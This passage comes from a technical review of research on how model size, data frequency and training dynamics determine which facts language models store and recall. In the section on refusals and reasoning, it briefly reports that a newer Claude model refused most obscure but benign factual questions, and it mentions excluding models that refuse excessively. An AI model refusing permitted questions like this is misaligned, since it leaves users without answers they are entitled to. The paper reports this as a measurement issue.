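All-or-nothing scoring does not explain these results. The validation loss on the biographies falls whenever a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if it still ranks a wrong answer first. Gu and colleagues found the jump in this loss too, whereas on Wei's emergent tasks the loss improved before accuracy did.

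The theory also explains why longer training did not help the 70-million-parameter model. In a longer run on the same mixture, the model sees more of both the biographies and the web text, so the biographies remain the less valuable use of storage. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on data where some people appeared more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that occurred fewer than 508 times in the data, however many passes it made.

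Counts like this one should not be applied to other models. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, rarer sequences needed fewer presentations before a model memorized them. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The models learned common sequences first and were better at memorizing by the time they got to the rare ones. Larger models followed the same curve further, into rarer sequences. So model size seems to limit how rare a learnable item can be, but that limit is not a fixed number of exposures.

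### Teaching a small model more by showing it less

If frequency determines which facts a model stores, a developer can help a small model store some facts by making them more common. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without increasing the share of text from the knowledge-rich source.

One strategy was to remove some of the facts so that a small model could learn more overall. If a developer keeps a random quarter of the biographies but has them fill the same share of the training text, each remaining person appears four times as often. With the predicted exponent, the threshold model size falls by a factor of 2.9. A model that was too small to learn anyone from the full set may then learn most of the remaining quarter.

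Compact rewriting does not require discarding anyone. Gu and colleagues restated the facts in fewer words and added these versions to the data, again holding the source's share of the text fixed. A paragraph cut to a quarter of its length can appear four times in the same space. Both methods let models learn facts they would otherwise have missed. Neither method gave the models more storage, so these results are good evidence against a simple lack of room as the explanation.

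The effect complicates the common practice of choosing a data mixture with small test models. The test models in *Olmo 3* (2025) had 30 million parameters, and models of that size may learn nothing from a source that would be valuable to a much larger model.

### A skill with a threshold

Gu and colleagues also replaced the biographies with a task in which the model must calculate the slope of a line from the coordinates of two points on it. Accuracy again stayed low below a certain mixing ratio and rose quickly above it.

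A model could in principle do well on such a task by memorizing answers, which would make the task just another test of factual recall. An appendix therefore adds a task called Max-over-N, which also had a threshold. It has about 10^60 possible inputs, and no model could store the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them, so success requires a general rule.

The allocation argument can be extended to rules. A rule takes up storage and lowers the loss whenever the task comes up, so a model should learn it once no other use of that storage would lower the loss more. Unlike a list of birth dates, a rule may also be useless until the model has learned all of it, which would make the improvement even more sudden. But the number of bits in the slope rule is unknown, so the theory cannot predict how large a model must be to learn it when the task appears at a given frequency. The circuit account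 also predicts a sudden improvement on this task. Thresholds in skills are therefore weaker evidence for the storage account than thresholds in random facts, whose information content the experimenter chooses.

### How training falls short of the ideal

The theory predicts which facts an ideal learner would leave out, but real training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of text and never compares the value of different bits. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues studied how this process could lead a small model to neglect rare material.

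Huang and colleagues began with a simple network that had to learn 32 tasks at once, each of which consisted of predicting some numbers from others. The network's width limited how many features (patterns in the input that help with a task) it could keep. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of the task's frequency and the amount of the task's error that the feature removes. This is the same knapsack rule, applied to features instead of bits. The trained networks followed it closely. Narrow ones failed on rare tasks even when trained for up to ten times as long, although they could have learned any one of the tasks on its own.

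Training produces this outcome through interference between tasks. An example of a rare task moves the parameters a little way towards a solution. In a narrow network, the common tasks still have errors left to correct, so the updates from the next few thousand common examples push the parameters back and erase that progress before the rare task comes up again. A wide network has nearly solved the common tasks, so their updates are weak, and what it learned from the rare example survives until the next one.

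The threshold depends on how the examples are spaced, as well as on their frequency and the model's size. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch, so that the total number stayed the same. Longer gaps led to worse learning at every width, and the decline was much steeper in narrow networks.

They found similar effects in language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of invented tasks into this text, at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs of tokens. When examples of this task were rare, only the larger models learned the ordering.

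Lack of room cannot explain why the small models failed at the task. There are 100! ways to order 100 tokens, so recording the correct order takes about 525 bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with 20 million parameters could hold 40 million bits. An ideal learner might still ignore the task if other uses of those 525 bits lowered the loss more, so the small models' failure does not refute Gu's theory by itself. The theory is harder to reconcile with the effect of spacing, since models that saw 100 examples together every 100 batches did worse than models that saw one example in every batch.

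Measurements inside the models support the interference explanation. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve performance on the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and fluctuated widely from batch to batch. In the billion-parameter model it was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what those neurons had learned about the task.

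The interference and allocation explanations partly overlap. In the simple network, a rare feature survives training only if it is worth more than the least valuable common feature the network has kept. The ideal allocation has the same cut-off, so interference can be how training approximates it. Unlike a threshold caused by allocation alone, one caused by interference should move when the order of the data changes or when a training method protects progress on rare features, even if model size and feature frequency stay the same. Huang and colleagues do not claim their explanation is complete, and they did not test models above 4 billion parameters or small models trained on far more text than usual.

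A special token helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models cope with junk biographies without making any fact more common, which also suggests that the training process contributes to the threshold. If a similar marker let Gu's small models learn the biographies from a web mixture, much of the threshold would have to come from the training process rather than from the best use of limited storage.

### Why a broad test may show no jump

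The invented people in Gu's main experiments all appeared equally often in the training data, so the facts about them all had the same threshold. Real facts vary widely in frequency. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can make the transition more gradual, because facts of different frequencies have thresholds at different model sizes.

The threshold equation gives a rough estimate of the blurring. Suppose the most common fact on a test appears a thousand times as often as the rarest. The smallest model that learns the rarest fact must then be about 220 times larger than the smallest that learns the most common one if the exponent is 1.283, or about 400 times larger with the measured exponent of 1.152. Overall accuracy would improve gradually across that range even if every fact had a sharp threshold. Pan and colleagues observed this pattern when they sorted invented people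 into four groups by frequency. As models grew, the most common group improved first, followed by the others in order, and the average loss fell smoothly.

Separating facts by how common they are therefore helps when looking for thresholds in existing models. Gu and colleagues did this with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity. For models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, they estimated how popular a subject had to be before the model could answer questions about it reliably. This threshold popularity fell with model size roughly as a power law, and an appendix extends the fit to 30 models. However, a subject's popularity only approximates how often facts about it appear in training, and the families were trained on different data. Pan and colleagues avoided the difference in data by training their own models on FineWeb-Edu.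 Their smaller models could not answer PopQA questions about rare knowledge even after sufficient training, and the cut-off moved towards rarer knowledge as the models grew.

Overall performance can change smoothly with model size, as a test of scholarly references shows. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters to list ten publications on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. An automated system searched for each reference and scored its title, authors, year and other details. The scores followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the logarithms of model size and the number of works on the topic. These two quantities accounted for 60 percent of the variation across four model families, and for 74 to 94 percent within a single family.

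Many overlapping thresholds would produce a curve like this, but Smith and colleagues proposed a different mechanism. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another during recall. In their account, a fact's signal grows with its frequency in training, the background noise falls as the model gets larger, and the model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the noise. This too makes the threshold frequency a power law in model size, but without competition between facts for storage.

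The size of the exponent could in principle distinguish the two mechanisms. In Gu's theory it is tied to the web loss, but the signal-to-noise account doesn't fix its value, because it depends on how quickly signal grows with frequency and noise falls with model size. Smith's data cannot show which mechanism is right, because they contain only the number of works on each topic. An additional paper often introduces new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the frequency of any single fact remains unknown.

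## Do the facts that real models know follow the predicted thresholds?

If limited storage determines which facts a model knows, larger models should know rarer facts, and two models of the same size should know about the same number of facts even if one is years newer. Tests on released models broadly support both predictions. These tests have not found a sharp threshold for any individual fact, partly because most developers keep their training text secret.

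In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about rare facts rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, with the closest fit in the BLOOM family of open models. In 2024, Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can memorize rises in proportion to model size.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI (not the Li of Allen-Zhu and Li) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a small town was founded. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models, which range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question belongs to tier three, for example, if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier seven holds the questions that all six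 missed.

Tier one includes the capital of Norway, tier five the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and tier seven the country in which Tadekho Hill lies (Canada). Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. These are the results, in percent, for six models that Li did not use for sorting:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Average |
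|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 99 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 80 | 51 | 21 | 9 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1,600 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 | 77 |

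Li describes each tier with a logistic curve:

accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the tier reaches, k sets how steeply accuracy rises, and m is the logarithm of the model size at which accuracy is halfway to L. More obscure tiers have a larger m.

Seven staggered rises like these average out to a nearly straight line. Suppose models know nothing in tier one below 10 million parameters and everything above, and that the threshold is ten times higher for each later tier, reaching 10 trillion for tier seven. A model with 20 million parameters then averages 14 percent across the tiers, one with 200 million averages 29 percent, and one with 2 billion averages 43 percent. Plotted against the logarithm of size, these averages form a staircase that stays within about 7 points of a straight line. If each tier instead climbs steadily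 over a tenfold range of sizes, each climb starts where the previous one ends, so the steps disappear and the average alone doesn't reveal the seven thresholds.

Li fitted a straight line to the average accuracies of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Li also used the line to estimate a model's size from its score. When Li left each model out of the fit in turn, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and the 90 percent prediction interval extended about threefold in either direction. A threefold error in size corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy.

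The method is less reliable for closed models. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the first version of Li's study, which had estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. They flagged 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that Li's code had rounded negative tier scores up to zero. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

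### How much of the line comes from the design

The reference models determine much of the line's slope in advance. By definition, the first knows only tier one, the second knows two tiers, and so on, so the first five should average 14, 29, 43, 57 and 71 percent. These five range from half a billion to a trillion parameters, so a line from the first to the fifth rises 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured across all 93 models.

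Li's choice of questions explains the straight line better than the power-law distribution of facts on the web, which is Li's explanation. Li took equal numbers of questions from tiers whose reference models are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of size. On such a test, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size even if, as Lu and colleagues found, the number of known facts grows in direct proportion to size. The power law doesn't explain the line because it would make the number of known facts grow as a power of the cut-off frequency, not as its logarithm.

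Li also discarded about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. Li's reason was that such questions are often ambiguous. But some may concern facts that were more common in the smaller model's training text, and dropping those makes model size seem to matter more than it does.

The other 88 models fall near the line, which the design didn't guarantee. This is good evidence that size largely determines how obscure a model's knowledge gets. But the fit looks somewhat better than it otherwise would, because Li excluded models that refuse excessively or that later training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone accounted for 81 percent of the variation.

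If all models learned facts in the same order and size determined only how many they learned, scores on tier three would jump from 0 to 100 percent between the tier's two reference models, which have 7.6 and 32 billion parameters. In the table, scores rise from 13 percent at 1 billion parameters to 81 percent at 70 billion. Some of this spread is noise from sorting facts into tiers, since the 7.6-billion-parameter reference model scored 31 percent on tier three when by definition it should have scored zero. The rest suggests that models learn facts in different orders, as one would expect if their training texts differ.

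Li's data also suggest that how often a fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. For subjects that appear in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent of the time. Almost every mention of a famous bridge includes its name, but few include the year it opened. Gu's theory likewise sets a threshold for each fact, not for each subject.

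### Refusals and reasoning

Li gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer, so training a model to decline when it is unsure can lower its score without removing any knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51 percent. But the newer model refused 85 percent of tier-five questions, compared with 15 percent for the older one, so it may well have stored just as much.

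Reasoning before answering can also change a model's score without changing its parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60 percent when it answered directly and 77 percent when it reasoned first, but this was an extreme case. Across 30 such pairs of models, reasoning added 2.3 points on average. It helped most on tiers three and four and hardly at all on tier seven, which fits Li's view that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts but does not add new ones.

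### Has recall per parameter improved?

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed that models keep getting more capable for their size, a trend they called the Densing Law. They estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score, then divided this effective size by the model's actual size. From 29 open models they concluded that the best ratio doubles about every 3.3 months.

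If the storage account is right, factual recall should not improve like this, because no advance in training can fit unlimited random facts into the same number of parameters. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, fitting accuracy to the logarithm of size and the month of release. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points to accuracy. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, as Li assumed, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 1.3 points a month, or about 15 points a year.

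The measured rise was 0.13 points a month (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the top of that interval, effective size would still double about every 13 months. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against the pace of the Densing Law than against slow improvement.

At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month over a similar period. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though just ten models had published scores.

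Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the result in Li's first version by controlling for vendor and model family, removing the reference models, and changing the scoring. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero, compared with the 1.2 points predicted at the time. They think the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's finding limits the law's scope but does not refute it.

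Refusals could hide an improvement if newer models decline to answer more often. The scoring in Li's first version makes this less likely, because it subtracted a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. That scoring favours models that refuse rather than answer wrongly, but the trend was still close to zero.

Gu's theory would also predict a flat trend if developers had only trained for longer on the same data mixture, since extra training does not change which facts are worth storing. But developers change their mixtures too. The trend would also be flat if newer models store information more efficiently but use the extra capacity for something other than the facts in Li's test, which they may do.

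### Total and active parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggested that a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in nearly all its parameters, although it uses only a fraction of them on any one token. Results from the 41 released mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* support this. Total parameter count accounted for 67 percent of the variation in their accuracy, while the number of parameters active on each token accounted for 41 percent.

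As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, the gap exaggerates the advantage of total parameters over active ones, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which leaves little variation for a fit to use. In Li's first version, size estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.49 when based on total parameters and 1.69 when based on active parameters, so total parameters are a modestly better guide.

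It is less clear whether a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model holds as much knowledge as one in an ordinary model. Li found that mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. But the ones Smith and colleagues tested did worse than their formula for ordinary models predicted. Individual models differ by much more than either effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, beat the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro by 15 points when both answered directly.

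### Size and topic frequency in one formula

Li's line has no term for how common a fact is. Smith and colleagues included one in their study of scholarly references, which covered 38 models and 8,913 references in total. For 37 of the 38, references tended to be better on topics with more published works. The S-shaped curve they fitted to 16 ordinary models is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

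where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1.

For climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the formula gives a model with 8 billion parameters a score of 0.26 and one with 405 billion a score of 0.81. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works, the scores are 0.04 and 0.35.

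Size alone accounted for 42 percent of the variation, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60 percent. The figures within single families are higher, at 74 to 94 percent, but each comes from only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from training, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23.

According to the formula, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer publications. In Gu's experiments, the same increase let models learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. The two would agree if each publication were mentioned only about 2.3 times as often in a field with ten times as many publications. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

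Citation counts give a closer view of frequency. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Smith and colleagues found the same tendency across ten models. Each model listed only ten works per topic, probably those it knew best, so the medians do not show the most obscure paper it could have recalled.

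Smith and colleagues attribute their curve to interference between overlapping concepts, not a shortage of bits. If each concept is a direction in an n-dimensional space, two random directions overlap by roughly 1/√n, so four times as many dimensions halve the interference.

In the simplest version of this theory, the signal is proportional to frequency and the number of dimensions is proportional to the number of parameters, P. The threshold frequency then falls as 1/√P, so a model ten times larger recalls facts only 3.2 times rarer, compared with 14 times rarer in Gu's result. To match that result, a tenfold increase in frequency would have to make the signal only 2.7 times stronger. Smith and colleagues don't specify either relationship, so their theory could fit almost any measured threshold and is harder to refute than Gu's.

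These data give some support to the scoring account. When Smith and colleagues replaced their graded score with a yes-or-no check of whether the title belonged to a real work, the new curve fitted about equally well but rose more steeply with model size, with a coefficient of 2.08 instead of 1.48. But the graded score also followed an S-shape, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create that shape.

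Many wrong references were partly right, and the larger Llama models often cited a real paper with one detail wrong. Eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but human reviewers agreed with it in 94 percent of their ratings and never found that it had marked a fake reference as real.

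### Counting facts in the training text

A count of published works only approximates how often a fact occurs in training. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the disclosed training text of 21 public models and three of their own. They used the frequency of each fact, the distinctiveness of its terms and the size of the model to predict how accurately a model would answer factual questions without looking anything up. The predictions had an R² above 0.7 for models with more than 1 billion parameters.

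An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), covers four models with between 1.1 and 13 billion parameters, three of which the researchers trained themselves on 1.5 trillion tokens. They tested 12,468 facts, such as the location of Apple's headquarters, and phrased each type of question in 20 ways. For each fact, they counted the paragraphs that contained both the subject (Apple) and the answer (Cupertino). These counts accounted for 68 to 75 percent of the variation in each model's accuracy.

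The prediction improved when they allowed for how often the two terms occur apart. They used a form of mutual information,

I = P(s,o) × log [P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s) and P(o) are the shares of paragraphs that contain the subject and the answer, and P(s,o) is the share that contains both. In their example, a model finds it easier to recall where Nvidia has its headquarters than where Apple does, because "Apple" turns up in so many other contexts. This measure accounted for 78 to 84 percent of the variation. In Gu's experiments, where the people were invented and equally common, distinctiveness could not play this role.

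To include model size, the researchers took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and raised it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. A rescaled value of 0.5 becomes 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 13 billion. R² rose to between 0.84 and 0.86. But they fitted each model separately, so the exponent was constant within each fit. The improvement therefore shows that the relationship is curved, but it is little evidence that the formula handles size correctly.

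The value for that fact can never exceed 0.5, however large the model is. Jiang and colleagues report evidence of an upper limit on what a model can retain from this stage of training, but a good fit to a formula that must level off would be weak evidence for such a limit. In Li's test, scores on tiers five and six were still rising steeply between 402 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy on fairly common facts may level off while larger models keep learning rarer ones.

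In the 2025 study, accuracy rose steadily with the measure instead of jumping at a cut-off frequency. That doesn't rule out sharp thresholds, because a paragraph can mention both Apple and Cupertino without saying that Apple is based there. Counting only the passages that state a fact would give a more precise test. Researchers could then check whether the cut-off frequency falls with model size at the rate Gu's theory predicts. The PopQA results could not be used to check this because they relied on each subject's popularity.

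## Why do facts arrive late in training, and is storage the cause?

A model has the same number of parameters throughout training, so its storage capacity does not grow as it learns. Yet it can go thousands of steps without learning anything about particular people and then learn a great deal quickly. Zucchet and colleagues traced this delay to the circuit that retrieves facts. A calculation from their figures shows that the model had far more storage than it needed.

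### Three phases of learning

Their standard model has eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. It trained on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, 20 appeared in training and the other five only in tests, so the model could not pass by repeating a sentence it had memorized.

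In the first, very short phase, the model learns what values each attribute can take. A model that knows only this has an average loss of about 9.8 bits per attribute. The loss stays at that level throughout the second phase, with accuracy close to zero. In the third phase, the model learns which values belong to which person, and the loss falls.

The plateau's length grew nearly in proportion to the population, from 4,000 to 256,000 people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person. One possible statistical reason is that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that a birthplace goes with the name.

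### How the model recalls a fact

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to complete the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with "Shanghai". In simplified form, the recall circuit does this in four steps:

1. At "Zhu", heads in the first attention layer gather the earlier parts of the name, so that this position represents the whole name.
2. Feed-forward layers at the same position use the name as a key and add what they have stored about the person, such as the birthplace and the employer.
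3. At "of", heads in the last attention layer look back to the name and pick out the birthplace, because the wording calls for one.
4. The model converts this information into a high probability for "Shanghai".

During training, corrections travel through the circuit in the opposite direction. If the model gives "Shanghai" a low probability, the correction passes back from "of" to the words the heads attended to. It reaches the feed-forward layers that need to store the birthplace if the heads attended to the name, but most of it goes to irrelevant words if their attention was spread over the whole sentence. The model therefore stores facts very slowly until the third step works.

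### Giving a new model trained attention

If the missing circuit causes the plateau, a model that starts with the right attention patterns should not plateau. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies of it during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention patterns at every layer with those that a saved copy produced for the same text. The new model still had to learn all its other parameters, including the feed-forward layers that store the facts.

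The new model learned without a plateau when it used attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns saved during the plateau also helped, and later ones helped more. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. Early in training, the heads learn to attend more to words such as "native of", which indicate the type of attribute, and less to the name. This helps with general statistics but keeps corrections from reaching the place where the model stores individual facts.

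Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau. The first-layer heads that gather the name form within a few hundred steps, so the third step of the circuit is probably the slow one. The evidence that this step is the slow one is weaker than the evidence that attention causes the delay, because the experiment replaced all the attention patterns at once. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar order when trained models learn new facts, with the upper layers first learning how to retrieve the facts and the lower layers filling in the content later.

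### Was the model short of storage?

In these biographies, the birth date has 74,400 possible values, the birthplace and current city have 800 each, the university has 200, the major has 100 and the employer has 500. Together, these attributes contain 58.7 bits of information per person. The names come from 810 million combinations, which adds 13.6 bits per person in a population of 64,000. At two bits per parameter, the model could hold 88 million bits.

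| People | Bits to store (millions) | Share of capacity | Average exposures per person in 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 512 |
| 64,000 | 4.6 | 5% | 32 |
| 128,000 | 9.1 | 10% | 16 |
| 256,000 | 18.0 | 20% | 8 |

Two bits per parameter is too high an estimate of capacity for such short runs, since Allen-Zhu and Li needed about 1,000 exposures to reach it. But Zucchet and colleagues got a model of this design to learn 95 percent of the attributes of 128,000 people in 16,000 steps by changing the order in which the people appeared in training. Those attributes amount to about 7 million bits, nearly twice the information for 64,000 people, so the model had room for the attributes of 64,000 people even with few exposures.

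A shortage of storage therefore did not cause the plateau. Competition from other text, which explains the thresholds in Gu's theory, could not have caused it either, because the model trained only on biographies. The plateau also persisted in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters.

When developers train larger models for longer, only those models may get past a plateau like this, so it could be mistaken for a storage limit. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some emergent abilities arise in this way. Such a plateau probably doesn't explain the results for Gu's 70-million-parameter model, because longer training did not help it.

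### Why learning is slow and then sudden

The plateau also appears in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a single attention layer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant words and give the right answer. It proves that when subjects far outnumber relations, the model first learns to answer from the relation alone. For example, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

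In one test there were 32 possible answers, eight for each of four relations. The loss started at five bits, paused at three bits when the model had narrowed the answer to eight options, and then fell to zero. Since the model eventually learned every fact, it must have had room for them during the pause.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* that models learn from the template words first because these words, which express a relation, appear in many people's biographies, while a name appears in only one person's. They found the same plateau in Pythia-160M. During the plateau, the model gave similar answers whenever the template was the same, regardless of whom the sentence was about.

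This explains why names come last, but the sudden improvement needs a further explanation. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a model that receives T tokens, each a list of d numbers. Only one token matters, and the model must learn both to attend to it and to transform it correctly. At first the relevant token gets only 1/T of the attention, so the transformation improves slowly. Until the transformation is partly right, however, attending to that token brings little benefit. Each then improves the other, and progress accelerates. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

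(√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)

Doubling the length of the text slightly more than doubles the length of the plateau. The model has exactly as many weights as the correct transformation requires, so it always has room for the solution. In a two-layer transformer, the plateau also lengthened with T and d, though at different rates.

In this theory, repetition shortens the plateau. If d is 64 and the relevant token is the same in half of all examples, the plateau is about a quarter as long. The model quickly learns to handle the repeated token and, in doing so, learns where to attend. This helps it learn the other tokens too.

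### Uneven data

Biographies show the same effect. Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others in the training data, with the i-th most common person appearing in proportion to 1/i^α. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. The model could build the recall circuit from the few people who appeared often, then use it for everyone else.

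Once the circuit exists, uneven data slow the model's learning about people who appear rarely. Training on a small group first and then evenly on the whole population worked better, and the model learned 95 percent of the attributes of 128,000 people. To check that the benefit did not come simply from concentrating on fewer people, the researchers also trained a model evenly on 83,000 people. It learned 98 percent of their attributes, which would be only 63 percent of the attributes of 128,000 people.

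The strategy added no parameters or training steps, so if a model fails to learn rare facts, it may be worth changing the order of the data before changing the model's size.

### Confident errors about unknown people

During the plateau, the model spreads its probability over all plausible values for everyone, including people it has never seen. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Soon after the model began to learn individual facts, its loss on these people rose above that of a model with no individual knowledge, which can only happen if it puts too much probability on wrong values.

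The recall circuit may explain why these errors begin when the model starts to acquire knowledge. Once the feed-forward layers use a name as a key, an unfamiliar name can partly match the keys of people the model has learned about and retrieve their attributes. The errors began while most of the model's storage was still free, so full storage did not cause them. The model was less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned about, so its confidence could help detect such errors.

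### New facts can damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues next took a model that knew 64,000 people and trained it only on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

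The attention patterns hardly changed, so the recall circuit was probably intact. The researchers reproduced the damage in a small network with no attention at all, which suggests that storing new associations in the feed-forward layers disrupts the old ones. Further training on people the model had already seen was much safer. In one run, accuracy on 120,000 rarely seen people rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

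Lack of room is again a poor explanation, and Wang and colleagues have direct evidence against it. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then only on biographies of another 20,000. Its accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people fell from 95 percent to 25 percent. When old biographies made up a tenth of the later training text, the model scored 94 percent on the original people and 96 percent on the new ones, so it had room for both groups.

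Some of the apparently lost knowledge is still in the model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model finally answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46 percent when they used 24 varied examples per fact. The difference came from how they taught the later facts, while the teaching method for the earlier fact had no clear effect.

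Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69 percent of the increase in the log-probability of the original statement. Twenty facts were too few to fill its storage, and a test that scored only answers would not have detected what the model had retained.

How a fact is tested also affects when a model seems to learn it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight models. The models could judge whether a stated answer was correct before they could produce the answer themselves, and later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce answers more than their ability to judge them. The gap between the two abilities did not show in the training loss. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on the same documents 100 times. Factual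 recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model's predictions of text did not get worse.

### Gains and losses in ordinary pre-training

Before these studies, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had tracked how models trained on ordinary text learned and forgot facts. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 steps apart.

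Each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to the facts, but the gain then faded. The model lost about as much of the gain between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure as it did between 100 and 1,000. Identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one.

OLMo models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure to a fact than those trained on 170 billion. This seems to conflict with Zucchet's finding that facts about new people become easier to learn as training goes on, but OLMo may have built its recall circuit before the first of these measurements.

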